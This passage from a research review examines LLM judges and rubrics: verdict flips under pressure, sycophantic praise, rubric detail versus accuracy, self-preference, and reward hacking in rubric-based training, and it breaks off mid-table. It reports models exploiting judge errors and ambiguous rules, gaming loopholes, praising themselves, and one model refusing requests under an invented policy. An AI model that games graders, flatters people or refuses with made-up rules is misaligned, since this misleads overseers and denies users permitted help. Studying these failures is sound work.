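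Judges changed their verdicts more often on unclear cases. The less the nine judges had agreed before any pressure, the more likely a verdict was to change later (average correlation of 0.59 in absolute value). Human disagreement showed the same pattern. On WildGuard, judges faced with claims of a consensus changed 37.0% of their yes-or-no verdicts where human annotators had been split and 26.6% where they had been unanimous. The problem of verdicts near a cutoff applies here too. The 26.6% rate is also worrying because people found those cases clear.

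The difficulty of a case may stop mattering under enough pressure. The researchers had chosen hard cases, so they repeated one WildGuard test on a random sample. Claims of a consensus changed 16.3% of verdicts in the random sample and 29.0% in the hard one. But when three other models each argued with the judge for up to ten turns, adapting to its replies, at least one of them changed the verdict in about 70% of cases in both samples.

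Repeated claims of a consensus changed 25.1% of yes-or-no verdicts about toxicity and 70.7% of those about whether an AI wrote a text. The task with the vaguer wording therefore had fewer changed verdicts. "Toxic" has no exact boundary, whereas AI authorship is a matter of fact, although the judge can't check it. As with self-preference on code, uncertainty about the facts may matter more than uncertainty about the wording. This comparison is only suggestive because the tasks also differ in other ways.

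In one comparison, the study varied the rubric, asking judges to assess political answers either for hedging or for refusing to answer. Judges changed their verdicts more often on refusal, even though it sounds like the clearer criterion. Repeated claims of a consensus changed 69.2% of yes-or-no verdicts about refusal and 54.0% of those about hedging. When simply asked again, without any challenge, judges changed 8.0% of refusal verdicts and 0.1% of hedging verdicts. Neither rubric is a more detailed version of the other, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether adding detail helps.

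On the tasks with known answers, 56–63% of the verdict changes that scripted challenges produced were away from the truth, so letting authors argue with these judges would usually lower accuracy. This could occur even if judges don't find false arguments more convincing. If a judge starts out right 70% of the time and reverses verdicts at random, 70% of its reversals will be mistakes.

### Praise for work that is hard to mark

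Models also flatter people more when the quality of their work is a matter of opinion. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured how far a model's praise exceeds what the work deserves:

excess praise = praise given − praise warranted, or 0 if the result is negative

How much praise is warranted depends on how good the contribution is compared with what one would expect from that person. "Great work!" may suit a five-year-old who solves a simple sum, but it is excessive for an engineer. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised people excessively in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning, 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry. GPT-5.4 reached 53.9% on moral reasoning.

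The pattern fits elastic justification, since it is easier to call a weak moral argument "nuanced" than to call a wrong chemistry answer correct. But the moral tasks were also long written arguments, which give a model more to compliment, so comparing subject areas can't separate the two explanations.

Vague standards also make praise harder to grade. Vennemeyer and colleagues' measure of excessive praise ranked an excessive response above an acceptable one 91.9% of the time, compared with 70.0% for a GPT-5.4 judge without their framework. Some of this advantage comes from tuning, because they fitted the measure to their own labels before testing it on other labels they had written. Two experienced teachers agreed with those labels only moderately. An explicit standard can help a judge reproduce its author's view of flattery even when other reasonable people disagree with that view.

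Graders of other kinds of sycophancy have similar trouble. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) found that judges of AI tutors disagreed most about replies that mixed correction with empathy, hedging and partial concessions. *FIGS* (2026) shows that verdicts about sycophancy can depend on which model does the grading, even when the answers and prompt are the same.

### Rubrics that reward agreement

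In all these cases, something interfered with the judge's assessment of the work. A judge can also produce sycophancy by following its rubric faithfully. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* with 20 harmless-sounding values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote a rubric emphasising each value, and the researchers paired each rubric with one that favoured the opposite.

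The prompt for writing the rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but many of them rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric rewards answers that "validate" the user's views and penalises answers that challenge the user's position. The social harmony rubric rewards answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". These rubrics still contain vague words, but they clearly favour sycophancy. A judge that lets a false claim pass under the social harmony rubric is following the rubric rather than exploiting its vagueness.

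The researchers then trained separate copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, with the different rubrics. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, a training judge scored each from 1 to 5, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, they tested each copy on about 3,300 messages in which a user made a claim, and counted how often it went along with a claim it should have challenged.

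| Training rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Value emphasised | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Opposite emphasised | 36.93% |

The average gap between the paired rubrics was only 2.95 percentage points, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It also grew during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, with no sign in these figures of levelling off.

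Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately chose values likely to reward sycophancy, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. When they tried 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. The opposite rubrics reduced inappropriate agreement by only about one point on average compared with the neutral rubric, even though many of them explicitly told the judge to reward correction and penalise deference.

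## Do tighter rubrics make grading less biased?

Tighter rubrics often make LLM judges stricter, and sometimes make them agree more with one another. There is hardly any evidence on whether tighter rubrics stop a judge from favouring an interested party. Most experiments that changed the rubric and kept the answers fixed used judges with no stake in the result, so these experiments couldn't measure favouritism.

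The results are easier to follow if we separate consistency, accuracy and bias. Judges are consistent if they give the same answer similar scores, and accurate if their scores match what the answer deserves. Bias here means that judges with a stake in an answer score it differently from judges with no stake. The table shows invented scores for an answer that deserves 6 out of 10.

| Result | Outside judge 1 | Outside judge 2 | Judge that wrote the answer |
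|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent but unbiased | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Consistent and unbiased but inaccurate | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Nearly accurate but biased | 6 | 6 | 7 |

A researcher who measures only agreement would prefer the middle row. That row also shows a general tendency to score too high, which many papers also call "bias". This tendency does little harm to a ranking if it raises every score equally, but favouritism can change the winner.

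### Removing the criteria, then the official answer

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested what a rubric contributes by removing parts of it. The six judges were two models, GPT-5.6 Luna (a small OpenAI model) and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. They graded answers to open-ended questions from Taiwan's national exams, and had also written answers to those questions themselves. The full rubric included the official answer, where one existed, and criteria with defined score levels. For 12 of the questions, Lin had the judges regrade the same answers without the criteria, and then without the official answer as well.

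Removing the criteria changed very little. The intraclass correlation was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, and scores rose by 1.6% of full marks. Also removing the official answer cut the correlation to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks, or nearly 2 points on a 25-point question.

The correlation fell partly because judges moved away from the marks they had given with the full rubric. They also gave different writers more similar marks, which lowers the correlation by itself. On the typical question where the writers' marks had differed, the spread shrank to 68% of its original size.

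The damage depended on whether a judge could work out the answer on its own. On a maths question and one of the civics questions, the judges separated the writers as well as before. On questions that a judge could check only against the official answer, the spread between writers fell to between 30% and 36% of its original size. More reasoning effort, which had made almost no difference with the full rubric, now brought the judges' marks closer to their earlier ones. A judge without the official answer has to solve the question before it can grade it.

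*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also recommends giving judges an example answer that deserves full marks. It found that small changes to a prompt, such as reordering the score levels, shifted judges' scores.

Lin's experiment was small, and three of its 12 questions, all writing tasks, had no official answer. Removing the criteria left the judges with nothing to grade those three against, so the claim that an official answer makes criteria redundant rests on the other nine. The criteria may also have helped the judges agree a little, since the average gap between the highest and lowest scores rose from 0.122 to 0.145 of full marks without them.

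No human graded the answers either, so the experiment is much better evidence about consistency than about accuracy. The best check on accuracy was to have the judges grade the official answers. These averaged 0.957 of full marks once the judges could no longer see them as a reference, so the judges were marking down some correct answers while raising scores overall.

### Detail, strictness and accuracy

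A judge that passes fewer bad answers seems harder to game, but it may also fail more good ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, counted both kinds of error. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. Ten judge models, all shown the official answers, then marked each response right or wrong. Their instructions ranged from a minimal prompt to a long one with 14 worked examples, a list of principles and a step-by-step procedure.

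In this study, leniency is the share of a judge's errors that are wrongful passes. The long prompt cut leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy barely changed, from 96.6% to 96.0%. A judge whose only mistake in 600 answers is passing a wrong one has a leniency of 100%. If it also failed one correct answer, its leniency would fall to 50%, even though it would be less accurate.

The table separates the two kinds of error, using the paper's error totals and leniency rates. Under each prompt, the ten models each judged every answer at two levels of reasoning effort, giving 20 verdicts per answer.

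| Answers | Prompt | Wrongful passes | Wrongful fails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 | minimal | 330 | 76 | 96.6% |
| All 600 | long | 249 | 226 | 96.0% |
| 47 ambiguous | minimal | 297 | 62 | 61.8% |
| 47 ambiguous | long | 229 | 87 | 66.3% |
| Other 553 | minimal | 33 | 14 | 99.6% |
| Other 553 | long | 20 | 139 | 98.6% |

Wrongful passes fell by about a quarter, but wrongful fails tripled, and total errors rose from 406 to 475. Most of the drop in leniency came from judges failing more correct answers, since the change in wrongful passes alone would have lowered it only to about 77%.

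The long prompt worked better on the 47 ambiguous answers, on which fewer than 90% of the combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed. It removed 68 wrongful passes and added 25 wrongful fails there, so judges became both stricter and more accurate. On the other 553 answers, its main effect was to add 125 wrongful fails. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra made 85 of the 159 errors on those answers with the long prompt, but only one each with the minimal prompt.

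Some of those extra fails may have been correct. For the 553 clearer answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' majority verdict as the truth, and judges with the long prompt had only a third of the votes. If those judges noticed a flaw that the others missed, they would have been outvoted and counted as wrong. The researchers settled the ambiguous answers by hand, so the improvement on those is more trustworthy, although it covers only 47 questions.

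The long prompt also set a stricter standard. It required the judge to check the reasoning and to mark the whole answer wrong for one critical error, even if the final answer looked plausible. A long prompt with generous rules might have had the opposite effect, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of strictness.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) show that the effect of adding detail to a rubric depends heavily on what the detail asks for. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 grade 72 reports on the security of invented cloud computing systems. They had planted one flaw, such as a missing or fabricated finding, in each of 48 reports, and the other 24 were correct. Without a checklist, the model passed every correct report, but also every report that left out a finding.

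The researchers then tried checklists of yes-or-no questions, and a report had to pass every check. Six checks written by hand passed 95.8% of the correct reports and failed every flawed one. Twelve checks written by Claude Opus 5.5 also failed every flawed report, but passed only 4.2% of the correct ones. Nearly all the checks that failed correct reports required something the task did not, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Both checklists were tight, in that different Claude judges applied them almost identically, but only the one written by hand reliably separated correct reports from flawed ones.

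Asgari and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in RAGTruth, a collection of AI-written answers in which human annotators marked any claims the source documents don't support. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote ten general checks for faithfulness, and the researchers varied how many the judge had to apply.

| Rubric | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| No checks, overall verdict only | 80.6% | 88.1% |
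| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Three checks were about as good as an overall verdict, and ten were much worse. One of the most damaging checks forbade any inference beyond what the source directly supports. It failed about half of the faithful answers to questions, because answering from several passages usually requires some inference.

Small error rates also build up when an answer has to pass every check. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, only about 60% of good answers pass (0.95^10), even though no single check would look faulty. The scoring formula can therefore matter more than the wording. In the security task, allowing one failed check raised the share of correct reports that passed a model-written rubric from 5.6% to 69.4%, while three rounds of rewording left it at 5.6%.

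A developer could easily mistake such a rubric for a good one. Before any changes, it caught 98.6% of flawed reports but judged only 5.6% of unflawed reports correctly. Its accuracy would be about 89% on a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed (0.1 × 5.6% + 0.9 × 98.6%), but 52% on a balanced set. Chen and colleagues cite related evidence that detailed rubrics help on reasoning tasks but hurt on coding tasks when they include irrelevant criteria.

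### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

Instead of adding criteria, a developer could rewrite only the clauses that judges read differently. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges: three Claude models and one small model each from OpenAI and Google. They broke each rubric into clauses, had the judges mark sample answers on each one, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rewrite the clauses that caused the most disagreement. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of randomly chosen clauses from the rest of the rubric.

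The procedure raised agreement between the judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts had rated from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting random clauses left alpha at 0.572, so the gain came from choosing the disputed clauses rather than from extra wording or examples alone.

Clarifying the disputed clauses didn't improve agreement with the experts. Han and Kim measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders order pairs of answers and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Tau was 0.501 with the original rubric and 0.494 with the clarified one, a difference well within the margin of error.

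The likely reason is that the model rewrote the clauses without access to the experts' ratings. It could identify clauses with several readings, but not which reading the experts had used. The Thai bar exam has the same problem. An editor could end the examiners' dispute by ruling that a missing citation loses nearly all the marks, or only a few. Either ruling would make the examiners agree, but only the exam's authorities can say which is right.

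On the other two datasets, HealthBench and a set of chatbot conversations, rewriting clauses had no clear effect even on agreement between judges. HealthBench was a weak test, because the researchers changed only 5 of its 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to 15% of the cases. On all three datasets, judges agreed with people slightly less when the researchers rewrote disputed clauses than when they rewrote random ones. None of these differences was statistically clear, but they give a developer no reason to treat agreement between judges as a substitute for human marks.

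Some disagreements also have little to do with what a clause means. Under one HealthBench criterion, an answer passes only if it doesn't ask the user follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer made up entirely of questions should fail, but then recorded the criterion as met. It seems to have taken "met" to mean that the fault was present. Rewording the criterion positively, or asking the judge for "pass" or "fail", might fix this without changing the standard.

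Asking a model to improve a rubric can make it much worse. In the security task, Asgari and colleagues had models review rubrics for ambiguity and gaps. The models added their own requirements to a handwritten rubric, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%.

They also removed a useful check because it was vague. An earlier version of one rubric, revised using human pass-or-fail labels, included a check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. With that check, the rubric caught every report that left out a problem the rubric's author hadn't anticipated. After they deleted it, the rubric caught between 8% and 25% of those reports. The check left more to the judge than a list of named problems would, but it covered omissions that no such list could. Deleting vague criteria can therefore reduce both a rubric's room for interpretation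 and its accuracy.

### Examples and separate questions

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with people throughout. It uses school essays and chatbot responses to instructions, all of which people had already marked. The judges were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, both now old models. They received all the criteria in one request, each criterion in a separate request, or each criterion in a separate request with added context and three examples of high, medium and low marks. The table gives Kendall's tau between the judge and the human graders for two of the tasks.

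| Judge and task | All criteria together | One at a time | One at a time, with examples and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, word choice in essays | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| Llama, word choice in essays | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o, following instructions | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Llama, following instructions | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Examples and context helped GPT-4o on nearly every essay criterion, but they lowered Llama's agreement on several criteria for this essay question. They barely helped when judges assessed whether a response had followed its instructions. Huynh and colleagues point out that the instruction-following examples came from different tasks with different criteria, whereas the essay examples answered the same question as the essay being graded. An example seems to help most when it shows what does and doesn't meet the criterion being judged.

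Asking about one criterion at a time made the largest difference on the instruction task. When the judges saw all the questions together, they strongly favoured "yes". One explanation is that an early impression affects later verdicts, as it does for people who have already picked a favourite. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can shift with the other criteria it assesses alongside it. Separating the questions makes each verdict less dependent on irrelevant information without changing the wording of the criteria.

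More complex rubrics tended to lower agreement with people, and splitting a judgment into parts didn't reliably raise it. On instruction following, GPT-4o agreed with people more when it gave a single overall score (0.536) than when it answered separate questions (0.464). This is partly because the share of "yes" answers gives every criterion equal weight, while people forming an overall view don't. A single disputed mark can also block a comparison under the strict rule that Huynh and colleagues used for essays, which ranks one essay above another only if it does at least as well on every criterion.

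In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, Metwally and McDuff (2025) describe a test at Google that replaced rating scales with a larger number of specific yes-or-no questions about health advice. Raters agreed significantly more with the yes-or-no format, and a version that left out irrelevant questions took about half as long to complete as the rating scales. A possible reason for the higher agreement, according to *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, a review of earlier studies, is that evaluators may fall back on standards from their own experience when the boundaries between rating categories are unclear.

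The Google team also tested whether the scores responded to quality. They had a model answer health questions using data from 141 people with conditions such as diabetes and high cholesterol, either with all of the data or without the most relevant measurements. An automated judge using the yes-or-no grading questions consistently gave lower scores to the answers written without those measurements. With rating scales, the drop was smaller and less reliable.

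This is evidence of better accuracy for only one kind of flaw. If some of the yes-or-no questions ask whether the answer uses the person's measurements, the same questions would catch missing measurements in any format. The change also made the rubric longer and more specific, so the benefit may not come from the yes-or-no format.

Precise wording does not remove some irrelevant influences on grading. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing the order in which a rubric lists its possible scores changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. The descriptions of the scores stayed the same, so clearer descriptions might not have helped.

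### Does favouritism shrink?

A rubric could make outside judges agree more and still leave the author's extra point in place, as in the last row of the first table. Pombal and colleagues, for instance, still found self-preference when judges gave separate yes-or-no verdicts, even when the criteria were entirely objective.

No published experiment appears to compare a detailed rubric with a loose one on the same answers and also compare judges with and without a stake. The medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, described earlier, come closest. Self-preference averaged 1.22 places with the study's five broad criteria and 1.26 without them (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.36), an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

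Ansari and colleagues go further than their results allow when they conclude that rubric design is not an effective tool for controlling self-preference. The judges ranked 91.5% of answer pairs the same way with and without the criteria, so the rubric hardly changed their judgments of anyone's work. Most judges would probably consider accuracy and completeness without a reminder. A rubric that listed the facts each answer had to contain might have changed both the rankings and the favouritism more.

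The experiment also shows that a judge's strictness can hide its self-preference. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, but it ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen when a judge marks its own answers down but marks other answers down further. If a study of tighter rubrics compared only raw scores, a general increase in strictness could therefore look like a fall in self-preference.

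Vaugrante and Hagendorff's data offer a rough test of whether a detailed rubric reduces bias, though they didn't design the experiment for this. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers, and one of the ten judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash, is also a Google model. Flash wrongly passed 74 answers under the minimal prompt and 61 under the long one, while the other nine judges averaged 28 and 21. The gap shrank from about 46 wrongful passes to 40, but the ratio rose from 2.6 to 2.9. The long prompt therefore made nearly every judge stricter without clearly making Flash more like the others. Flash may be lenient with all answers rather than biased toward Google's, and the experiment can't distinguish the two because it included no answers from other companies' models.

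The most promising remedy may be to give judges a reference answer. With the full rubric, which included one, Lin found no sign that judges favoured their own model family. On average, Luna judges gave Luna's answers 0.874 of full marks and Sonnet's 0.886, while Sonnet judges gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864. In Ansari and colleagues' experiment, where Claude Sonnet 5 had no reference answer, it did favour its own medical answers, by 0.65 places. The two studies used different questions and measures, so this is only a hint that the reference answer made the difference.

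Lin could have tested this directly, because the same models wrote and graded the answers in all three conditions, but the paper reports family preference only for the full rubric. Lin has released the grading reports for the other two, so another researcher could check whether a preference appeared when the official answer was missing. With 12 questions and two model families, the check would detect only a large effect.

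## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a rubric?

Training a model against a rubric raises its rubric score, but in several experiments the answers improved much less than the scores did, and in some they got worse. Part of the gap comes from judges giving credit for criteria the answers don't meet. The rest appears even when the judge marks every criterion correctly, because the model learns to meet the listed criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric omits. Loose wording in the rubric can explain only the judges' mistakes, and probably not all of them.

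### Reading a rule in one's own favour

Language models can use ambiguity to serve a goal without special training. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gave 14 models, all now old, a goal that conflicted with an ambiguous request.

In one scenario, the model had between 10 and 10,000 objects, such as gold rings. It had to keep as many as possible but hand some over when asked. A user then asked for "some" of them. People who ask for some rings usually want more than one, and 11 of the 14 models said so every time when the researchers asked them separately. Llama-3.1-70B still gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials (66%). Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave one, even when it had 10,000. Most of the other models gave more. The price of the objects made no clear difference, although a person would presumably give away more paper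 clips than sports cars.

A second scenario is closer to a rubric. In a card game, a player earns 10 points if the card "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. A heart-shaped card with an H earns 10 points if the H alone is enough, but 90 if the card must also be a diamond. Choi and colleagues prompted the model to get as many points as it could. They also ran each case with the points swapped, so a model that always read the rule the same way would get the higher score half the time. As a control, they included cards that earned the lower score under either reading.

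The table shows the four models that did significantly better than a fixed reading would allow.

| Model | Average result with an ambiguous rule (0 = always the lower score, 50 = fixed reading, 100 = always the higher score) | Wrong answers when both readings gave the lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.8 | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.7 | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o | 55.3 | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.0 | 2.6% |

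This roughly matches what elastic justification predicts. Claude gained about 20 points from the ambiguity but rarely claimed a score that the rule clearly ruled out. The contrast is much weaker for Gemini and Qwen, and some of the wrong answers were probably accidental. Llama-3.1-70B, which often exploited the word "some", scored only 51.4 here, so a model that exploits one kind of ambiguity may not exploit another.

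The results from a version about tax law are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-72B chose the lower tax rate about 69% of the time, but it also usually predicted that the government would want the taxpayer to pay less. Several other models made the same prediction, and some cited the theory that high tax rates can reduce revenue. If a model believes the government wants the lower rate, it isn't knowingly reading the law against its purpose when it chooses that rate.

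Choi and colleagues also tested models on 36 stories written by psychologists. In one, someone asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the worker can add a single sheet. Four of the five Qwen models chose this kind of loophole in 22% to 32% of trials. People's use of loopholes depends on whether the request comes from a boss, an equal or a subordinate, but the models showed no consistent pattern.

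In all these scenarios the prompt gave the models their goal, so they were partly following instructions. They could also read the rule they were exploiting, which a model in rubric training typically can't do.

### Training on a rubric the model never sees

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric. The model saw only the question and wrote 16 answers to it. A training judge then marked every criterion for each answer, and because these rubrics had no penalties, the reward was just the share of the total weight that the judge marked as met. The training method compares each answer with the others in its group:

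advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / spread of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

A single mistake by the judge can therefore affect several answers. Suppose four answers to the campus question deserve 0.70, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.30, which average 0.50. If the judge wrongly credits the worst answer with a criterion worth 0.35, its score rises to 0.65 and the average to about 0.59. Training then encourages the worst answer and discourages the two middle ones, which the judge scored correctly.

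A model can learn to exploit grading mistakes without understanding the rubric or the judge, as long as it produces varied answers and some of them happen to benefit from a mistake. Learning this way is also inefficient. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the medical rubrics in the untrained model's prompt, its answers met about 75% of the criteria by weight, compared with 25% when it saw only the questions. In the medical training run with the weaker of their two judges, the model never got above 38%.

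### Exploiting the judge

The two training judges were GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and relatively weak, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues checked both against a panel of three leading models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On answers from the untrained model, 10.3% of the weak judge's medical marks were passes that the panel's majority rejected, compared with 4.8% for the strong judge. In science the figures were 19.8% and 5.5%. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judge errors in training, rubric judges generally err by accepting too much. Training amplifies wrongful passes more than wrongful fails, because a model tends to repeat whatever earned it a high score.

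To measure the effect, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria a model had just learned to satisfy, meaning those that the training judge marked as met now but not 25 training steps earlier:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria. If all three panel judges reject four of them and only two reject a fifth, the exploitation rate is 40%. The fifth doesn't count because the rejection must be unanimous, which makes the measure conservative.

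| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the whole panel rejected about two thirds of the apparent new successes. The rate rose by a similar amount when Mahmoud and colleagues trained versions of Qwen with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't confined to very small models.

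The rate can rise even if the model isn't finding more of the judge's mistakes. If a model newly meets 60 criteria and gets undeserved credit for another 40, the rate is 40%. If it later newly meets only 20 and gets undeserved credit for another 37, the rate is 65%, despite fewer mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of undeserved credits did grow during training, but a slowdown in real progress probably also raised the rate.

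The medical model made real progress even with the weak judge. The panel's score for it rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. Its score on HealthBench, which a different model graded, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The weak judge's scores kept rising, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have had no reason to stop training.

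Fan and Yoon (2026) found a more severe version of the problem in *MetaRubric*. They trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with either GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, and in both runs the training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell. They also took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had GPT-5.5 delete everything a particular criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8% of the time. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, those rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's rate by only about 11 points more than deleting filler did. Some edited answers may still have contained traces of the required content, but probably not enough to explain rates this high.

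### Latitude in the reader

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, even though both had the same rubrics and grading instructions. A developer therefore can't tell how much room a rubric leaves a model just by reading it, because that depends on what the judge will accept, which can be far more than the wording allows.

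Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs into three kinds of error. The table applies each to the campus question.

| Error | Share | Campus example | Does the wording leave room for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion is "names a bus and gives the fare", and the answer only names a bus | No, because the instructions require every part |
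| Inferring unstated content | 34.6% | The criterion is "states that walking is free", and the answer only calls walking a good choice for students | Some, if it is ambiguous whether a hint counts as a statement |
| Accepting a related topic | 29.4% | The criterion is "says how often the bus runs", and the answer says that the service is reliable | Some, if it is vague how closely the answer must match |

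The most common error was passing a criterion that the answer only partly met. The grading instructions required every judge to fail a criterion unless the answer met all of it, but the weak judge often did not follow them. It broke a clear rule instead of exploiting a vague one, as did the judges that picked winners after Pan and colleagues had told them not to. The mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training.

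It is harder to tell whether the judge or the wording caused the other two errors. Fan and Yoon describe a patient who asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent, and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit. The judge is plainly wrong if the criterion is "asks for the patient's location", but its reading is defensible if the criterion is "considers the patient's location". In that case, the model has found real room for interpretation in the rubric.

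Mahmoud and colleagues' data can't show how often undeserved credit came from an ambiguous criterion and how often it came from a judge's mistake. They had GPT-5.4 explain each case in a sentence beginning "The verifier failed because it", where "verifier" means the judge. A case would therefore count as the judge's failure even if two careful graders could read the criterion differently.

Judges make similar mistakes outside medicine and science. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a coding task in which the model had to read a file before editing it. The judge gave credit for a file that the model had just created, apparently on the grounds that the model already had its contents. In another case, the judge ignored a criterion about which language to use and rewarded English because the user had written in English.

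Some exploitable biases are unrelated to any criterion in the rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges a bias by adding a fixed bonus to the reward for features such as particular words or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start later when the feature was less common in good answers than in bad ones. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without any bonus scored 47.4, but the one that learned to praise itself scored 36.1. The fixed bonus made these biases unusually easy to exploit, so the experiment shows what a bias can do but not how common such biases are.

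A more explicit standard may not prevent this kind of exploitation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup in which a strong judge wrote a rubric for each prompt and a weaker judge, Qwen3-14B, used it to grade answers. The rubrics raised the weaker judge's agreement with the strong one from an alpha of 0.42 to 0.61. When the weaker judge had also been trained on the strong judge's scores, the rubrics raised agreement from 0.88 to 0.90. Models trained against the rubric-guided judge still earned high training rewards but poor scores from the strong judge.

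### How far to trust the panel

All of these results treat stronger models as the reference, but those models can be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, using an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. The strong training judge scored about the same as the panel, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5.

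The gap between the two training judges therefore looks smaller when they are compared with human experts. In science, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 75.8% of marks and the strong judge on 92.1%, a difference of 16 points, but their accuracy against the experts differed by fewer than 6. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and the answers came from different models. But the leading models may also share readings that experts would dispute, as they did in the Thai bar exam. A doctor might have given some of the credits that Mahmoud and colleagues count as undeserved.

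Training can also produce answers that fool strong judges. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, one small model learned to refuse requests, invent a policy that prohibited them and then praise its own refusal. Both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 often rated these responses highly. If the panel was fooled in a similar way, the measured exploitation rate would be too low.

### Exploiting the rubric

In the campus example, even a perfect judge would reward an answer that recommended the airport bus, so a model that learned to recommend it would be exploiting a flaw in the rubric rather than an error by the judge.

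Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this in the medical run with the strong judge by having the three panel models compare the trained and original models' answers to 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On 304 of the 432 questions where neither method produced a tie, the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

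Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
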